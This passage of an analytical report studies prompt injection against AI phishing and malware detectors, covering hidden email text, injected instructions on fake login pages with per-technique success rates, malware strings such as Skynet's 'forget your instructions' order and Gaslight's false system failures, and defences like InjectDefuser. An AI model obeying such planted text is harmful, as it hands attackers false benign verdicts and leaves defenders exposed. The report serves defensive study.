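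Vendors' counts are weak evidence of how often these emails succeed, because they include only emails the vendor detected. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Barracuda's findings, wrongly describes detected emails as having evaded detection. Vendors also have a commercial incentive to publish samples their products caught, because these advertise both the threat and the product. They might never learn of an email that got past their product.

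Confirming that hidden text got an email past a filter requires testing the email with and without the text. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that delivered most of the loan emails, told Microsoft that it ran this test on its own screening system and that invisible characters did not change the verdicts. The company has an interest in that result and did not say how many messages it tested. None of the vendors reports a test in which hidden text changed a commercial filter's verdict from malicious to benign. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), also from a security vendor, reports only a handful of documented victims of prompt injection of any kind.

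EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025 and cited by Mimecast, is the clearest demonstration that text in an email can control an AI reader. It allowed an email to extract data from Copilot without a click from the user. Because Copilot is an assistant, the flaw does not show whether an email could change a filter's verdict.

### A test of three LLM classifiers

Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. Each model read the text of an email and labelled it phishing or safe. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, GPT-4o was right 95% of the time, Claude 94% and Grok-3 88%. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

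For the rewording test, the researchers chose phishing emails that all three models had recognised and used GPT-4o to rewrite them in professional business language. This left 189 usable emails. They then made six versions of each, every one with a different injected command, for a total of 1,134. The commands included a false order from a supervisor and a false notice that a security system had verified the sender. In a separate test, they added a single command to the 1,000 original phishing emails. They also translated a small set of emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

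| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded phishing missed | 4.2% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Reworded phishing with an injected command missed | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Original phishing with an injected command missed | 4.2% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Legitimate English emails flagged | 10.0% | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Legitimate translated emails flagged (average) | 13.7% | 24.1% | 43.3% |

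Rewording alone deceived GPT-4o and Claude more often than rewording with an injected command. Claude missed 24 of the 189 reworded emails (13%) but only 33 of the 1,134 versions with commands (3%). The most likely explanation is that the two models took the command as a sign of phishing. Grok-3 caught every email that was only reworded but did slightly worse when commands were added.

The injected command may have caused little of Grok-3's 12.3% attack success rate on the original emails. Hasan and colleagues counted every missed email as a successful attack, including any that the model would have missed anyway. Without any attack, Grok-3 was wrong on 12% of the balanced set.

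After translation, each model still caught at least eight of the nine phishing emails in every language, although with so few emails one miss changes recall by 11 percentage points. The models also flagged many more of the 170 legitimate emails, and Claude's false-positive rate rose tenfold. Analysts at an organisation that receives mail in these languages would have had far more false alarms.

The paper's conclusion gives attack success rates of 10–40%, but the highest rate in its rewording and injection tests is 12.7%. Some of its other figures are also doubtful. For example, it reports a recall of 87.5% in a test with 20 phishing emails, which would mean detecting 17.5 emails. The researchers used a fixed list of commands, so an attacker who revised them in response to the models' answers might succeed more often. They also did not test hidden padding, the method that Sublime sees most.

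### Hidden text as evidence of phishing

Sublime's product treats an injection as a reason to call an email malicious. Scholten and Filar list the hidden passage in the browser-data sample as one of the signals, along with the redirected link and an unfamiliar sender. The product's AI analyst also recognised the story in the health-insurance email as irrelevant text meant to evade filters. Microsoft's new filter for prompt injections also treats an injection as evidence against the email.

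Hidden text by itself is much weaker evidence, because legitimate senders use it too. Marketing emails hide tracking images, and many emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, only one of which is displayed. Mimecast also lists footers, accessibility features and remnants of templates as legitimate sources of hidden text. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail in August 2025, but its sample consisted of emails that customers had reclassified, which may differ from ordinary traffic.

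Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 emails are phishing, and that half of the phishing emails and a tenth of the legitimate ones contain hidden text. A rule that flags all hidden text would catch 500 phishing emails but also flag 9,900 legitimate ones, a precision of about 5%. Suppose also that hidden commands to an AI appear in 1% of phishing emails and 0.01% of legitimate ones. A rule that flags only those commands would flag about ten of each, which raises precision to about 50%, but it would miss 99% of the phishing emails.

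The first version of Microsoft's search for invisible characters matched emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits before the loan campaign came from security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing samples. A filter that quarantined every email containing an injection could therefore block an email warning the security team about one.

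A filter can also remove hidden text before the model reads the email. Cisco Talos recommends this, and Microsoft advises organisations to strip invisible characters before they search an email for keywords or pass it to an AI. Microsoft Defender can also take a picture of the message and extract the visible words. Removing hidden text stops legitimate senders' hidden footers from counting against them, but it also discards evidence. A filter can protect these senders and keep the evidence if it records the hidden text as a possible warning sign and gives the model only the visible text.

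Neither method deals with visible text that the recipient is unlikely to read. The browser-data passage was in small grey letters, and a recipient could have found it by scrolling past the blank space. Below it the phisher had pasted an unrelated conversation with a customer-support desk, which made the email look like ordinary business. Because business emails often end with a long quoted conversation, a filter can't simply remove such text or treat it as a sign of phishing.

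## Phishing websites that instruct the AI detector

Most phishing emails lead to a website where the victim is asked to enter a password or card number. The phisher writes nearly everything that an AI detector reads on such a site. Koide and colleagues planted text in imitations of well-known login pages, measured how often the text stopped four LLMs from reporting the pages as phishing, and built a defence called InjectDefuser.

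### How a detector combines its evidence

The study builds on ChatPhishDetector, an earlier system by the same researchers. ChatPhishDetector opens a suspected page in a browser, lets the page's scripts run, and collects the web address, the resulting page code and a screenshot. The LLM receives all three in one prompt and returns a true-or-false verdict in one field and the reasons in another. The next program in the chain acts on the verdict.

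A detector that compares a page's screenshot, code and address can find contradictions that it would miss by checking only one of them. For example, the screenshot may show Microsoft's logo and the code may contain a form that collects passwords, while the address belongs to a domain that Microsoft has never used.

A phisher can change a page's address, code and images, but the page still needs the brand's logo and a form to fool its victims. The phisher normally can't use the brand's own domain, so the logo and the domain don't match. Removing that mismatch is harder than adding text that explains it away or stops the model from reporting it.

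Koide and colleagues classify the text that phishing websites use to instruct AI detectors by technique and by where it appears. They list five techniques, from cover stories to endless tasks, and six places: the page's metadata, its scripts and comments, hidden elements, visible text, images, and the web address.

A phisher can hide a message to the LLM in the page's metadata, for example at the end of a long title, because a browser tab shows only the start. Other messages work because a browser interprets code strictly while an LLM tolerates mistakes. If a phisher writes a slightly incorrect version of the marker that ends a page, the browser ignores it, but the LLM may treat the page as finished and the next sentence as an instruction from its operator.

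### Results of the controlled test

The researchers made login pages that imitated ten brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They wrote 25 messages and put each one in eight positions on each page, which gave 2,000 pages. Every page had a meaningless random domain name, a strong sign of phishing. Without the messages, all four models recognised all ten pages as phishing in every trial.

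An attack counted as successful if the model returned anything other than a valid verdict of phishing, so the attack success rate includes refusals and answers the next program could not read, as well as wrong verdicts. Each model was tested with three prompts: a one-sentence question, a detailed prompt that explained how to analyse a page, and InjectDefuser.

| Attack success rate on 2,000 pages | One-sentence question | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
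|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Larger or stronger models were not always safer. Llama 4 is larger than Gemma 3 and beats it on standard benchmarks, yet it did worse here with every prompt. The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 a lot but made Grok 4 Fast worse, perhaps because Grok treated the injected text as part of its long list of instructions.

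The next table gives GPT-5's results by technique. The figures for breaking the output format follow from the totals.

| Technique | Examples from the test | GPT-5, one-sentence question | GPT-5, InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming legitimacy | University research, a security company's demonstration | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Changing the role | An optimistic person, a weak AI, a debugging mode | 35.6% | 0% |
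| Provoking refusal | Requests for violent, illegal or copyrighted material | 15.9% | 0% |
| Breaking the format | Different field names, a different data format | Just under half | Under 1% |
| Flooding with work | An answer in binary code, a full copy of the page | 42.8% | 1.0% |

Claims that the page was legitimate worked best. With the detailed prompt, they succeeded on 99.8% of pages against Grok 4 Fast and 94.3% against Llama 4. The models accepted the page's stated purpose even though the domain name was obviously wrong.

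The model sometimes judged the page correctly even when a message broke the output format. When told to answer as a police dog, GPT-5 put a bark in the verdict field but wrote in its explanation that the page was imitating Microsoft on an unrelated domain. A human reader would have understood the warning, but a program expecting "true" or "false" could not have used the verdict.

Text in the page code usually misled the detectors more often than text a person could in principle see. GPT-5 failed on only 5.2% of pages with faint visible text, compared with an average of about 45% for the other seven text positions. Llama 4 failed on 98.6% of pages with text in scripts or comments. Gemma 3 was hardly affected by text in images, probably because it could not read the text well. This protection will disappear as models get better at reading images.

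Koide and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because LLMs have learned the genuine addresses of such famous brands. But the test may also have helped the attacker, because the links and scripts on the imitation pages were harmless dummies. In one answer, GPT-5 cited them as evidence that the page was academic research. On a working phishing page, the code that sends the password to the phisher might have contradicted the cover story.

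A separate test put messages only in the web address, combining five messages, four parts of the address and ten brands to make 200 addresses. With the one-sentence question, the attack success rate was 20% for GPT-5, 33.5% for Grok 4 Fast, 22% for Llama 4 and zero for Gemma 3. All 40 of GPT-5's failures came from one well-known phrase that tells a model to ignore its instructions. GPT-5 refused to analyse any address containing the phrase, though it did not obey it. Most of Grok's failures occurred because a content filter classified the address as an attack and returned an error. In these cases, safety measures recognised the hostile text, but their response left the detector without a verdict.

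### Parts of existing detectors

Some detectors use an LLM for narrower tasks. PhishLLM and KnowPhish use an LLM to check whether a page requests login details, and KnowPhish and PhishAgent use one to identify the brand it shows. Other parts of each system combine the LLM's answers with further evidence. Koide and colleagues tested each of these two tasks on 40 screenshots, made by placing each of four messages in faint text on ten brand pages.

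| Task (40 screenshots) | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the page request login details? | 20.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| Which brand does it show? | 12.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With so few screenshots, 2.5% is a single failure. The researchers also did not run the complete detectors, and had to write their own version of the brand task because the published descriptions of KnowPhish and PhishAgent were not detailed enough. The results still matter for any system that looks up a brand's genuine domain. Some models identified an invented university or company from the injected text as the brand, and a detector relying on that answer would search for the wrong organisation's domain.

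### How InjectDefuser works

InjectDefuser does not change the model. It changes the prompt and checks the answer, using four components.

InjectDefuser puts the page code between two markers that contain a long random identifier. A phisher can't predict the identifier, and so can't forge a matching end marker. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as untrusted and never to follow instructions there. It also tells the model to reject common excuses, such as research, education, demonstrations and emergencies, because a page can claim to be legitimate without including any instructions.

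The identifier makes the boundary hard to forge, but the model still reads the text on both sides as one input, so the boundary works only if the model follows it. The markers also enclose only the page code, so a message in the screenshot reaches the model unmarked.

The prompt gives the full web address and then lists its parts separately, including the subdomain, domain and path. Phishers often put a trusted name at the start of a long address, where it is only a subdomain and does not identify the site's owner. Listing the parts shows the model which domain the phisher registered.

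A small LLM identifies the brand from the page's title and description. InjectDefuser looks up that brand's genuine domains in a database and adds them to the prompt, so the main model can compare the page's address with information that did not come from the page.

A program checks that the AI detector's answer has the right format, all the required fields and no unexpected ones. It corrects small errors and flags serious ones as a possible prompt injection.

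Koide and colleagues did not measure what each component contributes, arguing that the components depend on each other and that removing one would create an unrealistic system. The models' explanations provide some evidence, however. GPT-5 was right in 1,995 of its 2,000 answers but mentioned an injection in only 871. In more than 1,100 cases, it was therefore right without mentioning the attack, and the mismatch between brand and domain may have been enough.

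### Cost and remaining failures

With GPT-5, the analysis took an average of 14.65 seconds per site, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own processing. The longer prompt added at least 573 tokens per page, or about $720 per million pages.

False positives could be a more serious drawback. The controlled test could not measure them because all 2,000 pages were phishing, so a detector that labelled every page as phishing would have achieved the best possible result, an attack success rate of zero. Koide and colleagues recognise that strong warnings about injections can make a model suspicious of ordinary text on a genuine site, and they expect the list of genuine domains to prevent this. But a small business is unlikely to be on the list, and many site owners publish instructions to bots for defensive reasons. Suppose a scanner reads 100,000 pages, of which 1,000 are phishing. If the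 warnings caused it to flag an additional 1% of the clean pages, analysts would receive 990 more false alarms, almost as many as there are phishing pages.

All five of GPT-5's remaining failures were answers in a broken format. A system that blocked or held every page without a readable verdict would have stopped them, along with the refusals in the address test. Koide and colleagues warn that such a policy would also affect legitimate pages whenever the system failed for an unrelated reason. Holding pages for human review would avoid wrongly blocking them but could overwhelm the reviewers.

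The other models' results are much worse. With InjectDefuser, 62% of attacks on Llama 4 succeed, so an organisation could not safely rely on that combination. InjectDefuser also did not always improve on the detailed prompt. On web addresses, 2% of attacks on Grok 4 Fast succeeded with the detailed prompt and 8% with InjectDefuser.

### Checking who owns the domain

Comparing a page with outside facts seems a better defence than teaching a model to distrust text. A phisher can write anything on a page but can't make Microsoft the owner of the page's domain. This helps only if the detector can find out who owns the domain and checks the owner against the right brand.

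Brands own many domains that look suspicious. They register misspellings of their names so that phishers can't, and buy new domains for products and campaigns. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) gives the example of google-web.com, which belongs to Google. Mashood and Nabeel asked four models whether particular domains belonged to 36 frequently imitated brands, using up to 50 genuine domains and 50 others for each brand.

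When relying on memory, the models wrongly rejected 74% to 92% of the genuine domains, because they nearly always answered "no" when unsure. Web search did not reliably help, partly because the search tool often failed. The models did much better with WHOIS, a lookup service that can show a domain's registered owner. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with WHOIS and web search, recognised 1,203 of 1,498 genuine domains and wrongly accepted only one of 1,795 others.

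A match was therefore strong evidence that the brand owned the domain, but the lack of a match was much weaker evidence of phishing, since even this combination rejected a fifth of the genuine domains. Some brands, including Cloudflare, Discord and Pinterest, hide their registration details behind a privacy service. Mashood and Nabeel recommend using the ownership check to clear a brand's own domains and then examining the rest, rather than flagging every domain that fails.

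Their figures probably overstate how much WHOIS helps the models, because the researchers used the same registration records to decide which domains were genuine. They therefore marked the models largely against the source the models had consulted. Registration records are harder to exploit than page text, but whoever registers a domain supplies the owner's name, so a phisher could enter a brand's name. The test was not designed to catch this, because a matching name could put a domain on the genuine list.

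A model can also misinterpret a correct record. In another task, the models had to name the brand associated with a domain, or the brand it imitated if it was a lookalike. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the correct brand for 70% of the lookalike domains from memory but only 12% with WHOIS data, because it mistook the registered owner for the brand.

### Brands missing from the list

InjectDefuser avoids these lookups by keeping its own list of brands and their domains, which someone has to maintain. In the experiments, the list contained the brands that the test pages imitated, so the correct domains were always available. If a bank is missing from the list, the model has to rely on its memory and on the text of the page, which the phisher controls. An outdated list can also make a brand's new domain look fake.

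An LLM could help write the list of genuine domains, but only if someone checks the result. When Mashood and Nabeel asked LLMs for 50 domains per brand, 82% of the domains the best model gave were genuine. For less familiar brands, the models invented plausible domains that did not exist. If an invented domain got onto the list, a phisher could register it, and the detector would treat the phishing site as genuine.

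The lookup also relies on text the attacker writes. InjectDefuser's small model identifies the brand from the page's title and description, but a phisher can leave the brand out of both and show it only in a logo. The phisher can also try to manipulate the small model with planted text, which misled existing detectors in the brand test. A more robust version would also identify the brand from the logo and visible form, and treat any mismatch with the title as suspicious. Some scams, such as a page offering free gift cards, imitate no brand, so there is no genuine domain to compare them with.

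### Phishing on trusted domains

Phishers can also publish pages on a domain owned by a well-known company. Google, for example, lets its users build pages under sites.google.com. If a phisher builds a fake Google login page there, a check of the main domain correctly shows that Google owns the domain, even though the phisher wrote the page. A system that cleared every domain owned by a known brand would let the page through without reading it.

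Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind in *MemoPhishAgent*. The team, mostly Amazon employees, built a detector that Amazon uses on about 60,000 high-risk web addresses a week. They compared it with an older design that uses an LLM to identify the brand in a screenshot and then checks whether the brand matches the domain. They added a sentence to screenshots of phishing pages hosted by large platforms, claiming that the page was the platform owner's official site. When the platform was Google's, the older design compared Google's name with Google's domain and found a match.

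| 500 real web addresses from social media | Recall without injection | Recall with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Older two-step detector | 80% | 52% |
| MemoPhishAgent | 90% | 88% |

The fact about Google was true, but the detector checked it because of the planted sentence. A detector can reduce this risk by recording which domains let strangers publish pages and judging pages there by evidence other than an ownership match.

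MemoPhishAgent gathers more of that evidence. Its LLM chooses among five tools, which read the page text, inspect the screenshot, examine single images, follow links and redirects, and search the web. It also keeps a memory of earlier investigations. On real web addresses from social media, adding web search to the other tools raised recall from 76% to 91%. But attackers can influence search results. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found a site with hidden text meant to make AI systems recommend a phishing page that imitated a betting company.

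The small loss in recall under attack is encouraging, but the researchers altered only the screenshot. The tool that reads the page text still received the original text, which a phisher could also alter. The fall in MemoPhishAgent's accuracy from 96% to 86% is also hard to explain, because an attack that changed only phishing pages and lowered recall by two points could not have reduced accuracy that much.

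Chen and colleagues credit the memory with much of the resistance. If the agent finds enough similar past cases, it takes a majority vote of their verdicts instead of investigating again. They assume an attacker can't modify the memory, but a page that deceives the agent could leave a wrong verdict there. An outside service checks only the pages the agent calls malicious, so a mistaken benign verdict could remain and influence later votes. Recall fell from 91% to 84% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the stored verdicts, and to 75% when they reversed half.

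A phishing page on a hacked website benefits from the domain's age and good reputation. If a phisher adds a fake bank login to a dentist's website, a detector can still catch it by comparing the domain with the bank's real ones. But if the phisher imitates the dentist's own login page, the domain will match, and the detector would need other evidence, such as a form that sends passwords to an unfamiliar address.

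### Attackers who revise their text

InjectDefuser has not been tested against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps revising the text in response to the defence until the attack works. Koide and colleagues wrote a fixed set of messages without tailoring them to any particular prompt, and tested each technique separately. They also designed the defence, and its list of excuses to reject closely resembles the cover stories in their test. GPT-5's 0.3% therefore measures how well the defence handles attacks its designers anticipated.

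A phisher who can put up many pages and see which ones get blocked could keep the text that works, as spammers did with innocent words. The researchers cite an attack that uses automatic optimisation to deceive LLM judges and outperforms handwritten messages, but they did not try it on InjectDefuser.

Results from email suggest where such a search might start. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested several AI judges on 100 phishing emails, and measured each attack only on the emails that a judge had caught without it. Adding a forged verdict from an earlier moderation step got 24% of these emails past a judge called Jev, and combining two forgeries got 29% past it. False claims of authority, such as an administrator's approval, got only 3–5% past it. The same kinds of forged verdict had failed completely when Jev was screening inputs for another purpose, so a judge that resists an attack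 in one task may not resist it in another. The excuses listed in InjectDefuser's prompt do not include a false scan result, although the prompt's general warning against instructions and false system messages might still help.

Koide and colleagues searched urlscan.io, a public service that scans websites, and found no phishing sites with clear prompt injections. They searched for typical phrases, so they could have missed a cover story in ordinary language. Scholten and Filar showed that phishers already use such text in emails. At least one scammer has also used it on a website. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page selling "military" glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, and its author had labelled each attempt in the code with the method used to hide it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed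 case of such an attack deceiving a reviewer in actual use.

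## Two malware samples that address the AI analyst

Unlike phishers, malware authors can address an AI analyst without hiding the message from their victims, who never see the code. They can put the message in a comment, which the computer skips when it runs a script, or in a string, a piece of text stored inside a compiled program. Researchers described two samples with such messages, Skynet in June 2025 and macOS.Gaslight in June 2026. LLMs were already ordinary tools for examining suspect files when both were written.

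### Summaries and agents

VirusTotal, a Google service, lets anyone upload a file and see the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus engines. It receives over two million files a day. In 2023 it introduced Code Insight, which uses an LLM to explain what a file does. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) describes how Code Insight began with scripts under 25 KB and later expanded to compiled programs, whose decompiled code is often too long for a model to read. For Apple programs, other software therefore extracts the most informative parts first, including relevant strings, the outside functions the program calls and summaries of selected functions. Google's Gemini model reads only this digest and writes its assessment in one step. A message planted in a string could reach the model this way, even though much of the program's code does not.

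On 18 October 2025, VirusTotal ran Code Insight on all 9,981 Apple programs it received for the first time that day. Code Insight called 164 of them malicious, while the antivirus engines flagged 67. Manual reviewers agreed with Code Insight rather than the engines on 33 of those 67, including 30 that Microsoft confirmed as its own false positives. That leaves at most 34 programs flagged by both, so at least 130 of the 164 must have been flagged only by Code Insight, although Quintero and colleagues put that number at nearly 100.

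Some of the 130 were real malware. One program downloaded a script from a remote server, ran it and sent data back. No engine flagged it on the first day, but 11 did ten days later. Others were adware, game cheats or generators of pirated licence keys, which one analyst might call malicious and another unwanted. Quintero and colleagues do not report a manual check of all 9,981 files, so the test does not measure precision or recall.

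One of Code Insight's false positives was part of Hopper, a legitimate decompiler. The model correctly described a component that stays connected and carries out commands, but mistook it for a channel for an intruder to control a computer. The same behavior can be harmless or malicious depending on who uses the code and why, and the file alone may not show which. An attacker can exploit this ambiguity by claiming a harmless purpose.

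Other systems let the model direct the examination. Check Point Research describes set-ups in which a model such as OpenAI's o3 operates a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions. VirusTotal has also moved in this direction. Its *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025) announced a version of Code Insight that explains disassembled or decompiled code on request. In April 2026, VirusTotal (2026) described making Code Insight available to AI agents, so that the agents can use its results in their decisions without waiting for a human check. If a planted message makes the summary wrong, the error can then spread to a second system.

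Some analysts already accept AI output without checking it. In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the German antivirus company reports that some researchers said they regularly paste disguised code into a chatbot and treat its answer as fact, although they know it probably contains made-up details. The analyst also complains that convincing AI-written reports earn praise despite being full of mistakes.

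### Project Ire's accuracy

Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype announced in August 2025, goes furthest towards replacing the analyst. It classifies a file as malicious or benign without any information about the file's origin. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that standard tools first identify the file type and map the order in which parts of the program can run. An LLM then examines the program function by function, choosing among decompilers, isolated test environments and other tools. It records each finding in a log that a human can inspect. A separate validator compares the final report's claims with this log and with statements from human experts. In one case, the validator found no support for the model's claim that a function was there to obstruct analysis.

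Microsoft published results from two tests:

| Files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems could not classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The second test is closer to the work of a human malware analyst, who gets the files that automated tools can't classify. All the files were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized them.

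These figures imply that about 55% of the difficult files were malicious. Of 4,000 files, Ire would have flagged about 650, including some 70 harmless ones. It would have called the other 3,350 benign, but about 1,640 of them, nearly half, would have been malware. An analyst could therefore learn something useful from a malicious verdict but almost nothing from a benign one. An organisation that closed cases on Ire's benign verdicts, as Microsoft's phishing agent does with emails, would have released most of the malware.

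Microsoft says Ire was the first of its analysts, human or machine, to write a report strong enough to justify automatically blocking a particular malware sample from an advanced hacking group. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, said the agent had contradicted a human expert in several cases and been right, but he did not say how often the expert was right.

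The 2026 update, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, describes one file, a variant of a known Windows backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access). On 28 May, only one of 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged it. Ire classified it as malicious in one run without human help, and its description of the file's behaviour matched another company's published analysis of the backdoor. Microsoft's researchers had found the file by searching for samples that resembled that analysis, so they had good reason to expect malware, and this one success is weak evidence about Ire's recall.

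The file does show how a program's text can mislead a model. One function's name suggests that it controls a network driver, but the function makes the malware start when the user logs in. Ire called the name suspicious without claiming that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also contains an undisguised string in which the author claims to be Mustang Panda, the group that the other company had linked to the backdoor. Microsoft warns that such a string can bias an LLM's verdict even if it is only a boast or a leftover.

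Microsoft has not published new precision or recall figures with the update. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still gave the results for drivers, left out the 26% recall on difficult files, and described the release inside Defender as upcoming.

### Skynet

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal. Its author had named it Skynet and included a string instructing any AI reading the code to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware.

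Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the command and continued the analysis. The test covered only two models, though both were widely used at the time. The researchers thought the command was too clumsily worded to have come close to working.

The rest of the program also looked unfinished. It searched for the private keys that people use to log in to other computers, but printed them on the screen instead of sending them to an attacker. It started a client for Tor, a network that hides the user's location, and set up other resources that it never used. Check Point Research thought the program was a test or an isolated component. It could only guess whether the author had added the message for practical use, out of curiosity or as a statement.

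### macOS.Gaslight

macOS.Gaslight is a more capable program. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), a report from the research arm of the security vendor SentinelOne, describes a Mac backdoor that lets its operator run commands and take files through the messaging service Telegram. It can also collect browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. The operator has to supply the program's settings when it runs, and the sample did not include them, so SentinelLABS examined the file without observing an attack.

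SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The published evidence is that Apple's built-in malware scanner assigns the file to a family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea, and that a related sample also matches a second such family. Apple's rule recognises Gaslight only by its hash, a fingerprint of that exact file, so the match shows how Apple classified the file but is not separate evidence that it shares code with other North Korean malware.

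The 3.5 KB of text for AI analysts consists of 38 false system messages. Some say that the session's access has expired, that memory and disk space have run out, or that operations have repeatedly failed. Others warn of security flaws in the analysis itself. The block also imitates the formatting that an analysis program might use to separate a sample from its own instructions. This could lead a model to mistake the messages for reports from the program that runs it, and to stop, shorten its analysis or refuse to continue.

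The 3.5 KB block is probably about a thousand tokens long, too short to exhaust a current model's capacity. Any effect would have to come from how the model interprets its situation.

### An order and a false report

Skynet's author wanted the model to disobey its operator and give a false verdict. Gaslight's author gave the model a reason to stop that a well-behaved agent might accept, since an agent whose tools keep failing should report the failure. Training a model to ignore orders inside a file helps against Skynet, but not necessarily against Gaslight or malware with a cover story. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a laboratory attack of this last kind, in which text inside malware presents it as a legitimate security component and gives harmless reasons for its suspicious functions.

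An analysis program can check Gaslight's claims more easily than it can check a cover story. Its own records show whether the computer has run out of memory or the session has expired, so it can ignore anything the model reports about these conditions. Random markers like InjectDefuser's would also make the program's formatting harder to imitate, although the model might still treat the messages inside them as true.

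A false benign verdict looks like a completed analysis, so the defender may have no reason to reopen the case. An abandoned analysis is easier to notice, provided the system records it as incomplete. Ire's validator would not help with abandoned analyses, because a model that stops early makes few claims to check.

SentinelLABS does not report testing Gaslight's text on any model. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected the file when the report appeared, but this is not evidence that the text worked, because those engines do not depend on an LLM continuing its analysis. SentinelLABS advises developers to treat a sample's contents as hostile and to be ready to keep them away from the model entirely. Withholding the contents would also deprive the model of useful evidence that strings often contain, such as the address of an attacker's server.

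### Later tests and samples

The best later measurement is Cisco Talos's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), which traces messages to AI analysts through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In tests, the most effective techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Fetterman does not list Gaslight among the four families, so this figure does not measure how well Gaslight's text works. It does show that Skynet's failure against two models did not predict how better messages would do. Adding a few lines takes an attacker little effort, so one success in three may be worthwhile even if those lines make the file easier to find when they fail.

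The oldest family in Fetterman's collection, FRUITSHELL, dates from January 2025, before Skynet. It is a short script that gives someone else control of a computer, and a comment at the top tells AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, but Google has reported its use in real attacks. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts by at least four different authors.

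*GuardBreaker*, by the security vendor ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, used in the early stages of an attack in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and never reach the code below, which downloads further malware. ESET does not report whether the comment stopped any scanner. Koide and colleagues had earlier tested the same idea on phishing pages. Attackers have also planted messages to AI scanners in software packages, including those of the Hades campaign.

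ESET recommends that no single LLM have the authority to declare code safe, and that a missing answer trigger further checks. Using several models can help. If three models each failed independently in 35% of runs, all three would fail in about 4%. In practice, models often share weaknesses, so the true figure would be higher. A system that acts on any one malicious verdict would also act on the false positives of all three models.

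### The comparison with sandboxes

Check Point Research predicted that AI analysts would prompt hundreds of evasion techniques, as sandboxes had. Within about 15 months, researchers had found samples containing instructions to report no malware, false descriptions of the program, invented system failures and requests meant to make the AI refuse. At least two of the samples came from groups that vendors link to governments. The forecast was right that such techniques would appear, but the number of distinct ones still looks closer to a handful than to hundreds, and many of the known samples reuse old text.

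Researchers may be missing some of these samples. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes the toolkit that Talos uses to find them. The toolkit searches strings and other extracted data for text addressed to AI systems. This works well for a comment that begins by naming LLMs, but it would probably miss a cover story that reads like ordinary documentation and never mentions AI.

The comparison also has a limit, because evading a sandbox gives the malware author more control than writing a message to an LLM. Skynet makes six checks for a virtual machine, the kind of simulated computer on which most sandboxes run. It looks for telltale manufacturer names, network addresses and running programs. Malware that finds such signs can stop before doing anything incriminating. But a malware author who writes to an LLM doesn't know whether a model will read the file, which model it will be or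 what instructions it has, and the malicious code remains in the file for any other tool to examine.

Fetterman argues that planted text is always detectable because a model can only follow text it can read. This is true of a comment copied across scripts, since one rule that searches for FRUITSHELL's sentence would find all ten scripts that contain it. But a defender can read a cover story written for a single program without recognising it as false. To detect it, the defender has to compare the story with what the code does.

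## Experiments on AI-assisted reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without having its source code. When researchers find malware, such as Skynet or macOS.Gaslight, that contains text written for an AI analyst, they can rarely tell whether the text ever misled one. In a laboratory, they can give a model the same program with and without planted text and count how often its answer changes.

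### What the model sees of a program

Before an LLM reads a compiled program, other software usually extracts selected evidence, as it does for Code Insight. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) describes a system that collects most of the following from Windows and Linux programs.

| Evidence | What it tells the model | What the program's author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Strings | Messages, web addresses and commands stored in the file | Add any text without changing what the program does |
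| Names | What the author called functions and variables, if the compiler kept the names | Choose misleading names |
| File details | Maker, product, version and date | Enter false details |
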